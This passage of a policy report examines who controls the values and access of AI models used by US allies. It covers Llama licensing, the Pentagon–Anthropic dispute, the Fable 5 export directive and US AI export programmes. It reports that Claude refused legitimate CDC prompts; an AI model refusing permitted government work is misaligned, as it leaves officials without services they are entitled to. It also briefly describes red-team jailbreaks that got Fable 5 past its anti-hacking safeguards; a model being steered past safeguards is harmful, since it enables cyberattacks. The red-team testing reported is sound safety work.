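This largely settles who writes the rules. An ally that has renounced a weapon still in US service can train its model accordingly without asking Washington or Meta, and can keep the result secret from both. A model on the ally's own computers also keeps running if relations worsen, whereas Anthropic could disable its hosted models worldwide after the US order of June 2026.

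Meta still decides which governments may use Llama for defence. It considers requests for prohibited uses case by case, and Kaplan says it will consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". The US therefore has a say in which governments get permission, but much less control over what they do with the weights afterwards.

A licence restrains allied ministries that intend to respect it, but does little to stop a rival that has already downloaded the weights. GZERO Media reported that Chinese military researchers built a chatbot on Llama for tasks such as intelligence analysis and strategic planning. Meta said that the researchers had broken its terms, but dismissed the use of a single outdated model as irrelevant.

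Meta's public terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 withhold rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. Companies based elsewhere may still sell products in the EU that contain those models. Under these terms, a French contractor could not adapt a multimodal Llama for the French army, although an American contractor could. Kaplan does not say whether the exception for allies removes this restriction.

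### No documented transfer of a doctrine-tuned model

Scale offered Defense Llama "exclusively in controlled U.S. government environments". Scale's announcement, Kaplan's announcement and the EdgeRunner paper do not describe any government receiving a language model tuned to another country's doctrine for use without changes. This is only weak evidence that no such transfer has happened, since governments might well keep it secret. The AUKUS partners do exchange models that interpret sensor data, but those models do not advise a commander on what the law permits.

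Kaplan names Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI among the companies that will bring Llama-based products to allies, but he does not say whether they will train a new version for each country or adapt what they have built for American forces. Adapting the American version would be cheaper, but a Canadian or Italian officer who asked it when soldiers may open fire could get an answer drawn from US publications. The officer would need to know both countries' rules to notice.

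### What an ally's own tuning leaves open

An ally that starts from the ordinary Llama avoids Scale's choices but still inherits Meta's. Meta trained Llama 3 mainly on English text. It publishes both the pretrained models and post-trained chat versions. A ministry that chooses the pretrained model can do all the post-training itself but cannot undo Meta's choice of pretraining data. If it starts from the chat version, its own training may leave some of Meta's preferences in place, as Liu and colleagues found with one common method.

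Meta sees some of this influence as a benefit. Kaplan writes that the spread of open models like Llama will help ensure that "our shared values underpin the systems and standards adopted elsewhere". He does not list those values or say how Meta trained them into Llama.

One benchmark gives a rough idea of how much US military law general models already reproduce. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 commercial and open models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. A small version of Llama 3 chose the official answer 88.7 per cent of the time on average, and a version of Llama 4 chose it 94.3 per cent. Guessing among three options would give about 33 per cent.

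The scores do not show that Llama favours American doctrine over an ally's. Many of the questions concern principles that all the allies accept, such as the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A test of national values would need questions on which the allies' rules differ, and the benchmark does not identify those. Refusals were rare, though the small Llama 3 model declined some questions about when a unit may fire. Johns and colleagues had reviewed the questions to avoid violent content, so the low refusal rate is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a request to plan an attack.

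The allies also have no common test for the models they tune. Johns and colleagues used only US rules. EdgeRunner keeps its test sets hidden for national security reasons. It offers audits to US military members and civil servants, but not to officials of the allied governments that may buy its products.

A useful common test would put the same situations to every ally's model but let each country's lawyers write their own answer key. Otherwise, some models would lose marks for following their own country's law, and the allies could not tell a real legal difference from a model's mistake. Before running such a test, the allies would have to show one another rules of engagement that they often keep secret.

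### Meta's newer open models

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta thus became part-owner of the company that had adapted Llama for the Pentagon. In April 2026 it released its next major model, Muse Spark, without the weights. Meta still releases open weights, but it keeps its most advanced model closed.

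Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer, a set of models that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued at the time that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, Meta, 2026). But it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Wang also said he would welcome foreign users adopting the core principles of Muse Spark Open.

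Kaplan's permission for allies names only Llama. Muse Spark Open has a new licence, and Meta did not mention allied governments when it announced the release. Allies can keep retraining the Llama models they already have, but these will fall further behind newer models. An ally could use Muse Wonder only if Meta offered it as a service, and Meta would keep the weights.

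## Two US government actions in 2026 and their effect on allies

An ally that rents a closed American model depends on the company behind it, which has to obey the US government. In 2026 the government acted twice against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In March the Pentagon excluded Claude from military work because Anthropic would not drop two limits on how the military could use it. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off worldwide until the end of the month.

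### The demand for "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 they got a dedicated version, Claude Gov, and the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of what followed. Claude Gov's usage policy let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon had not treated either prohibition as a security risk.

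In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts, so the demand now applied to every developer.

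The US military's capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the distrust. Claude was available to US forces through the software company Palantir. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with partners beyond routine technical matters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use in question.

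On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of military procurement. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, and the government responded with four measures over the next week.

| Measure | Legal basis | What it restricted | Position in November 2026 |
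|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | He named no statute | All federal use of Anthropic's technology | A California court blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | The California court found none | Any business with Anthropic by firms that supply the US military | The same court blocked it |
| First designation, 3 March | Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces | Use of Anthropic's products in national security systems | The same court set it aside |
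| Second designation, 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Use of Claude in Pentagon systems, including by contractors | In force after an appeals court upheld it |

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California. It also sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to be brought there. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing. She also held that Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that the evidence did not show that Anthropic was one. The day after the designation, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic a "hostile party" wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

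The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling against Anthropic by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law more broadly, to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do what the government needs, whatever the motive. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, on the grounds that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without suffering for it and the Pentagon acted only when the company turned down a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this reasoning.

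The legal disagreement rested on a technical one about which layer of the model held Anthropic's rules. Judge Lin treated the two red lines as terms of a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Each new version had to pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before operational use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and then argued only that it did not trust the company.

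The appeals majority looked at training instead. The court said the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so the Pentagon would want newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape the behaviour of each one before handing it over. An incident in 2025 gives this worry some support. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested bad faith. But the incident shows that refusals built into a model can get in the way of legitimate government work even when nobody invokes a contract.

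Both courts described the technology accurately, and any ally that installs a closed model will face the same choice. It can keep its installed copy unchanged, which the developer can't interfere with but which will become outdated, or it can accept updates, each of which adds behaviour the developer has chosen.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can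 keep removing Claude from its systems.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI were also negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, and had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military work. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, an official said in February that one of the three had also accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and another source identified that company as xAI.

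OpenAI accepted the clause around the time of Anthropic's designation, but reportedly with conditions. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen, who heads a technology policy programme at Oxford University, lists restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and a ban on using the models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The models would also run only in the cloud, and security-cleared OpenAI engineers would work inside the Pentagon. Rosen notes that the contract is not public. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the agreed safeguards as "safety theater".

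OpenAI therefore appears to have obtained limits on the same two subjects over which Anthropic lost its place. Whether those limits restrain the Pentagon depends on contract wording that outsiders cannot read. If the contract forbids only surveillance that is already illegal, for instance, it adds nothing to the law. The practical conditions could matter more, because a developer that keeps its model in the cloud and has engineers on site may learn how the military uses it. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word.

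### Who should set the limits

The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability, because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but not the head of a software company. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the related D.C. Circuit case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If Americans want to ban autonomous weapons, Congress can do it for every supplier. A rule that lets developers add their own limits would also protect developers whose values Anthropic's supporters dislike.

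Officials also made a practical argument to Axios, saying that the boundaries of Anthropic's two categories were unclear and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a vendor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. A commander under attack may not have time to do that. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

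Anthropic's best argument is the one Amodei made to the Pentagon, that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The rules on autonomous weapons are weak for a different reason, which is that the Pentagon directive requiring rigorous tests of such weapons is, as Rosen points out, internal policy and not a statute. The military can revise it without a vote in Congress, so if it promises only to stay within the law, it still controls part of the limit on its own use of AI.

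Anthropic also argued from its own tests, which suggested that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. An arms manufacturer would be expected to warn its customer about a similar defect. The company said openly what it would not permit and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought this "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions was very different from the sabotage that Congress had in mind.

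The accountability argument gives the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic. The company has a stronger case for its red line on weapons than for the one on surveillance, because a developer knows better than its customer how often a model makes mistakes. How much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question that Anthropic's expertise gives it no special authority to answer.

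### Whose law counts as "lawful"

In a Pentagon contract, "all lawful uses" covers whatever US statutes, the US Constitution and the treaties that the United States has joined allow American forces to do. In OpenAI's localization policy for ChatGPT, by contrast, legal compliance refers to the law of the country where people use the product.

An ally might receive a model that a developer has trained to meet the Pentagon's standard, and so to help with anything that is legal for American forces. If an allied officer asked it to plan a strike with a weapon that the ally has renounced by treaty but the United States has not, the model's training would not lead it to refuse. The ally could forbid such requests in its own contract or system instructions, but it would first have to notice where the two countries' laws differ. If the United States later repealed a restriction, the meaning of "lawful"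 would change in every Pentagon contract, and developers might train the next version accordingly, even though the ally's own law had not changed.

Surveillance gives allies a more immediate reason for concern. Anthropic's red line protected Americans, and Rosen notes that neither its agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. Allied governments have worried about American intelligence collection since Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Even if Anthropic had won every point in the negotiations, its contract would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to monitor an allied country's population if American law allowed it. OpenAI's published red lines forbid mass surveillance without mentioning nationality, but it is unclear how they fit with its Pentagon contract while that contract remains secret.

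The two companies' positions therefore differed less for a Canadian or a German than for an American. An ally that wants its citizens protected would itself have to ask the developer or the US government for that protection.

### Allied programmes that use Claude

Rosen warned in March that the designation could cause legal, operational and financial trouble for NATO and Five Eyes partners that had built Anthropic's models into shared platforms and joint programmes. Rosen raised open questions about whether these partners could lawfully keep using Claude, who would pay to replace it, and when Washington might require them to replace it, but did not report that any ally had removed the model. Britain was exposed through Palantir, the main route by which Claude reaches its Ministry of Defence.

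The answers depend largely on who signed the contract. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and applied the ban to all contracts with the defence industry. An American contractor building a shared platform under a Pentagon contract would presumably have to remove Claude from it, even if most users were British or Canadian. If the British ministry bought the same software under its own contract, the designation would not directly apply. Palantir would have to maintain one version with Claude and another without it, or persuade the British to switch.

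Hegseth's order to contractors went further. It required every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, and its text made no exception for foreign firms. A European aircraft manufacturer that sold parts to the US Air Force could have read it as an instruction to stop using Claude in its own offices. Judge Lin's court suspended the order in March, and she later found that Hegseth had no authority to issue it.

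The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive the order to contractors, but the majority read the 2018 law as letting the defence secretary exclude a model because its developer insists on a restriction that the Pentagon rejects. An allied ministry that chooses a developer for its restrictions now has to consider whether the United States might exclude that developer from American systems too, which would also stop its models from running on platforms that the two countries share.

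### The Fable 5 directive

The June order, which was unrelated to military contract terms, required Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Older Claude models stayed available.

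The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the order, and considers it the first known use of export controls of its kind.

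The government's stated concern was cybersecurity. Fable 5 had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking, and the government believed someone had found a way around them (a jailbreak). Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix flaws in it. The company reviewed a report it believed was behind the order and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants that power to come from a statute with a transparent process.

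Britain's AI Security Institute had tested these safeguards before the launch. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 9 June the leader of the institute's red team, which tries to break models' defences, announced "substantial progress" towards a jailbreak that would work on almost any request. Within hours the team had obtained harmful answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. It is unclear whether this influenced Washington. The Wall Street Journal reported that a different jailbreak report, from Amazon, had alarmed the Commerce Department. The order, as Anthropic described it, did not exempt British citizens despite Britain's part in the testing.

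The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model. Anthropic began restoring customers' access on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### How other countries reacted

The evidence on foreign reactions comes mostly from experts and companies rather than from official statements. The Stanford FSI memo that recorded foreign concern about an American "kill switch" came from a workshop on 17 June, while the models were still offline. The memo says the incident also drew attention to how a powerful model might be misused, but that governments outside the United States and China tend to see such dangers as remote and were more worried about dependence. It predicts that many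 countries will seek guaranteed access to foreign models while building some domestic capacity in case the guarantee fails.

Some countries could offer or withhold things that American developers need, such as critical minerals, cheap energy or a large market. This may discourage Washington from cutting them off, but according to the memo, a country may be able to withhold them only once, because developers would then look elsewhere. Countries without such assets have little to bargain with.

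Scale AI's *The Cost of Control* (2026) suggests that the shutdown confirmed the fears of leaders such as the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had warned that the European Union could become a "vassal" without advanced AI of its own. Scale advises governments to prepare an alternative model, estimate how long a switch would take and decide what would trigger it. Scale sells AI services to governments, so it has an interest in persuading them that they need help rather than complete independence. But its advice about substitutes is sound, because a ministry that can change suppliers within a day has less to fear from a shutdown than one that relies on a domestic model with no replacement. Scale also notes reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, so these may not be a safe fallback either.

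### Control over rules and control over access

A government can have great influence over how a model behaves and still lose access to it overnight. If an allied ministry had persuaded Anthropic to tune Fable 5 to the ministry's national law, with instructions in its language and tests by its lawyers, that work would have become useless for 18 days from 12 June. Conversely, an ally with a copy of a model on its own servers may be able to run it for years without being able to change the values the developer trained into it.

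Holding a copy of a model prevents a technical shutdown but does not necessarily remove the legal risk. Lutnick's letter refers to re-export and in-country transfer, so American export law can apply to a model that has already left the United States. If a copy had been on a British military server, Washington could still have told the supplier to stop providing updates and support, and a British contractor that ignored a licence requirement would have risked American penalties. In an emergency, an ally might keep using its copy anyway, which a customer of a hosted service could not do.

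A government that controls access to a model can also influence the model's rules. When the restrictions ended, Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). If Anthropic changed the model or its safeguards to get the restrictions lifted, customers in allied countries received those changes too, without having taken part in the talks. In the Pentagon dispute, the government threatened Anthropic's military business, but the company kept its red lines. A threat to its sales in every foreign country would be much harder to resist.

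Stanford FSI's memo discusses a bargain in which Washington would guarantee allies access to advanced models in exchange for commitments on safety and security. This guarantee would have helped a hospital or ministry that relied on Fable 5 in June, but it would not have settled whose law the model followed. The memo expresses doubt that many countries would currently trust an American promise, and it describes making one that would survive a change of administration as an unsolved problem.

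## Export programmes for customizable AI

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign governments and companies complete packages of American AI, from chips to finished applications, and officials promote it as a way to obtain "sovereign" AI. The Commerce Department was taking applications for the programme in June 2026, when it cut off foreign access to Fable 5. The programme's rules specify in detail who may own the model in a package but leave the model's behaviour to the buyer and the seller. The French defence company Thales has published a different scheme, in which a buyer can retrain the model on data that the seller never sees.

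### The order and the call for proposals

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to get American AI standards and governance models adopted worldwide and to reduce other countries' reliance on technology from US adversaries. A "stack" is the set of technology layers that an AI product needs to work. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required consortia of companies to offer all five layers and set an application period of 1 April to 30 June 2026.

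| Layer | Examples | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services | Normally at least 51 per cent US content by value |
| Data | Pipelines and labelling systems | No supplier from a country of concern, or controlled by one |
| Models | AI models and systems | Normally a developer that Americans control and own at least 51 per cent of |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
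| Applications | Software for schools, hospitals, armed forces or ministries | Same as for data |

"Country of concern" is a legal category that includes China. The order's examples of applications were mostly civilian, such as education and health care. The call for proposals added law, defence and government administration, where the rules a model follows matter more.

An American company, called the anchor member, leads each consortium and cannot be a subsidiary of a foreign company. Foreign companies may join, but one can be the main hardware supplier or provide the model only if the Commerce Department accepts it as a "National Champion Enterprise". The department decides this case by case and accepts a company only for packages sold in its home country. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, gives the example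 of the French developer Mistral, which could supply the model in a package for France if American partners supplied the other layers.

Under a separate exception for open-weight models, the developer need not be American if an American-controlled company handles the deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. An American company could probably offer Apertus, the Swiss model with a published charter, but that company would then provide the fine-tuning. The programme excludes all open models from Chinese developers, so Thomson Reuters' retrained version of Qwen would probably be ineligible, even though it follows a public constitution that a buyer could amend.

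### The first 33 packages

Commerce received 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites.

The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the packages. Salesforce, an American business software company, offers AI agents that run on its own cloud architecture and use either its xGen models or models from other developers. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with a single deal without offering all five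 layers.

Designation puts a package on a "menu" that US diplomats show to foreign buyers. The consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal loans. The International Trade Administration guarantees none of this, and a designated consortium can still be refused a licence or fail to find a customer. Federal lending is also limited. The Institute for Progress in Washington estimates that the two main federal lenders can provide about $305 billion over six years for projects of every kind. That is less than half of what the largest American cloud companies expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone.

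Inclusion in the AI exports programme may change little for a company that already sells abroad. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. OpenAI's agreements with Estonia and Abu Dhabi, for example, did not need the programme.

### What the rules leave to the contract

Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and security, and which cybersecurity standards they will meet. Officials then decide whether the package is in the US national interest, considering the programme's requirements, the aims of the order, national security and cybersecurity. The call for proposals sets no conditions on how the model should behave, gives the buyer no right to retrain it and requires no test of its answers. The Department of Commerce's *FAQs* list reasons for rejecting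 an application, such as foreign ownership or a criminal investigation over export controls, but none concerns the model's behaviour.

Officials have described the programme's purpose in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the Department of Commerce (2026) press release that opened the call, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, promised the world a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, hoped in the same release that the world's AI infrastructure would be built on American "standards, and values". Neither explained which values he meant or how they would enter a model. A package could qualify with either a model tuned to the buyer's law or an American chatbot adapted only to the local language.

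Each contract therefore has to settle who writes the rules, and the buyer's bargaining power will affect the result. A wealthy state might insist on doing the post-training itself in a secure facility, while a small one would probably accept the standard product with some local instructions. Packages that combine several companies' products complicate this. If Salesforce supplied an agent that ran on an OpenAI model, Salesforce would be the developer in OpenAI's order of authority. The ministry using the agent might rank only as a user unless Salesforce passed on its instructions at the developer level.

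American policy could also conflict with a partner's law outside the model itself. Trump's order directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulation and to analyse foreign rules that make American products less competitive. A national law on how chatbots must treat elections or religion could be such a rule. Washington might then use trade talks to ask the partner to relax the law, and the partner would have to weigh keeping the law against getting the package.

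### Control at the point of use

In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026) describes the American offer as control at the point of deployment. The buyer decides how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, but the advanced chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control, even when a local company builds and runs the data centre. Kratsios' office has listed "technical customization" among the benefits partners should expect.

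Under this definition, a buyer would control the system instructions and the output filters. Depending on the package, it might also control post-training, but the developer would still choose the pretraining data. Chavez accepts that this may fully meet some countries' needs. A health ministry that wants reliable answers in its own language, based on its own clinical guidelines, may have little reason to care who controls the rest.

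The main objection is that the buyer still depends on the supplier state. Chavez notes that Washington has not promised continued access if its policy changes, a right to move to another supplier, or storage of data inside the buyer's country. It has also not made clear whether a buyer may use Chinese models alongside American ones. Companies that commented on the programme had told Commerce that customers worried about control over models and loss of access. The call for proposals, published two months after Chavez wrote, added no such guarantees, and the Fable 5 directive then showed how fast access could end.

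Washington can also exert control through chip exports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November, three days after the department named the consortia. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these countries if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company could therefore expand in Singapore without a licence that a Singaporean competitor would need. The United States has a real interest in keeping these chips from Chinese developers, but the rule also makes it easier for Singapore to rent computing power from an American company than to own it. IFP had named two of the five countries, Brazil and Indonesia,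 as markets that the export programme should prioritise.

Chavez thinks any American administration would face some gap between what it offers and what partners want, because the United States leads in so many of the technologies involved. The size of the gap depends on whether partners trust Washington to keep its rules stable. More partners are investing in alternatives. He counted about 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 2024 and, by January 2026, nearly 130 in more than 50 countries.

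### What the proposed remedies would fix

*American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends including American open-weight models in the export programme. Buyers could then write a model's rules as freely as allied users of Meta's Llama can. CNAS expects buyers to give up some performance in exchange, and it wants the programme to promote only models that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. Buyers would still need chips to run the models, and a developer might keep its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Chinese open models may not be an alternative, since Beijing has announced draft export controls that could restrict their release.

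Hosting the model in the buyer's country mainly addresses worries about data. IFP and CNAS would combine it with confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a program is processing it. A ministry could then fine-tune a model on medical or military records without the cloud provider being able to read them. Two American cloud companies already offered this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa in April 2026, though it costs more than ordinary computing. Confidential computing limits what American authorities could obtain through the CLOUD Act, because a provider cannot hand over records it cannot read. Chavez points out, however, that the legal power to demand them remains. The provider can also still switch off the service.

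Local hosting can make a service less reliable. CNAS cites Iranian strikes that disabled two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE, where rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. It argues that sovereignty should mean "continuity under crisis" rather than control over server location. This is good advice for physical threats such as bombs and fires, but backups abroad would not help if the American provider itself had to stop the service. The definition would also benefit American cloud companies with data centres in many countries.

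In its proposal, IFP openly says that American-operated cloud services appeal to the United States because they create "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" and let a provider revoke access if necessary. IFP presents the ability to revoke access as a safeguard when the buyer is not a close ally, but this same ability would worry a buyer who fears a kill switch.

Stronger contracts could reduce that worry. Chavez suggests clearer terms on when the United States may suspend a service, and practical rights to move data and systems elsewhere. These would give a ministry time to find a substitute and make an abrupt shutdown more damaging to Washington's reputation. A future administration willing to accept that damage could still ignore the terms unless Congress put them into law.

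IFP's proposed "sovereign evaluations toolkit" would combine hardware and software so that a buyer could test American models for itself. IFP suggests developing it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. A ministry could use the kit to check whether a model complied with local regulations, but to test for national values it would need to write its own answer key, as allies would for their military models. A failed test would not give the buyer the right to have the model changed. IFP's stated purpose is to build trust in American models over competing ones, so buyers have a reason to get their own experts to examine the kit too.

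CNAS would also favour consortia that include local companies. In Honduras, the Californian company MeetKai worked through the state telecommunications company, Hondutel, to set up a national AI platform. A local partner knows the country's law and institutions, so it may notice mistakes that a foreign developer would miss. It can correct them only if its contract lets it change the model, rather than just install and maintain it.

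A government that wants a model to follow its own law would benefit more from open weights and an independent test than from a local data centre. The data centre might reasonably come first for a government that mainly wants to protect patients' records.

### The view from Europe

GPPi offers two readings of the programme. In the first, the Trump administration has no coherent plan. It wanted to respond to popular Chinese open models, its departments disagree about how to deal with partners, and it is relying on industry to supply the strategy. In the second, the programme is an aggressive instrument of trade policy. Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying the whole American stack, or offer concessions on other issues to countries that buy American products instead of Chinese or domestic ones. GPPi thinks both readings may be exaggerated and the truth lies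 somewhere between them.

The Commerce Department chose 33 consortia in November. It may have selected so many because it has no clear priorities, or because it wants an American offer ready for every market. The contracts that follow will be better evidence of its aims, especially if they make access to one product conditional on buying another.

The programme is aimed mainly at countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies already have many customers, and GPPi advises Europeans not to assume that it is meant for them. Europeans still have to choose between supporting suppliers that are neither American nor Chinese, which costs more and currently means weaker models, and buying the best American technology and accepting greater dependence. Some European companies could profit from joining consortia. Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens were among those that showed interest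 during the consultation.

The national champion exception is the programme's most promising provision for a European government that cares about a model's values, because a domestic developer would pretrain and post-train the model. But the exception is too narrow for Mistral to use it to supply Germany, although an American company might be able to fine-tune one of Mistral's open-weight models and offer it there. GPPi adds that the programme could tie national champions more closely to American supply chains. A French model in such a package might follow French rules but still depend on American chips and cloud services.

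European procurement rules may be another obstacle. Chavez reports that the European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework treats low dependence on non-EU technology as an objective in its own right, so an American package could score poorly however much the buyer can customise it. He suspects that some such rules serve to protect local companies from competition and have little to do with security.

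### How Thales proposes to export retrainable models

Buyers of military equipment have another reason to want control, since the best training data often comes from their own operations. *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, by Addad, Blanchette and colleagues, describes Thales's proposal for letting the company, its home country and a foreign buyer improve the same model without sharing all their secrets.

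Suppose the product is a system that recognises vehicles in drone video. Thales first trains a model on data it already has. Its home country then lets the company retrain the model on recordings from the country's armed forces, except the most sensitive ones. The home country may continue the training alone, using tools from Thales and recordings that the company never sees.

The home country chooses which of its data may go into a separate export version of the model. A buyer whose forces operate in snow could work with Thales to retrain this version on the buyer's own winter recordings, then train it further in private. The buyer may also allow Thales to use some of those recordings to improve the home country's model. Both countries would then have a better system, and each would keep a version the other does not have.

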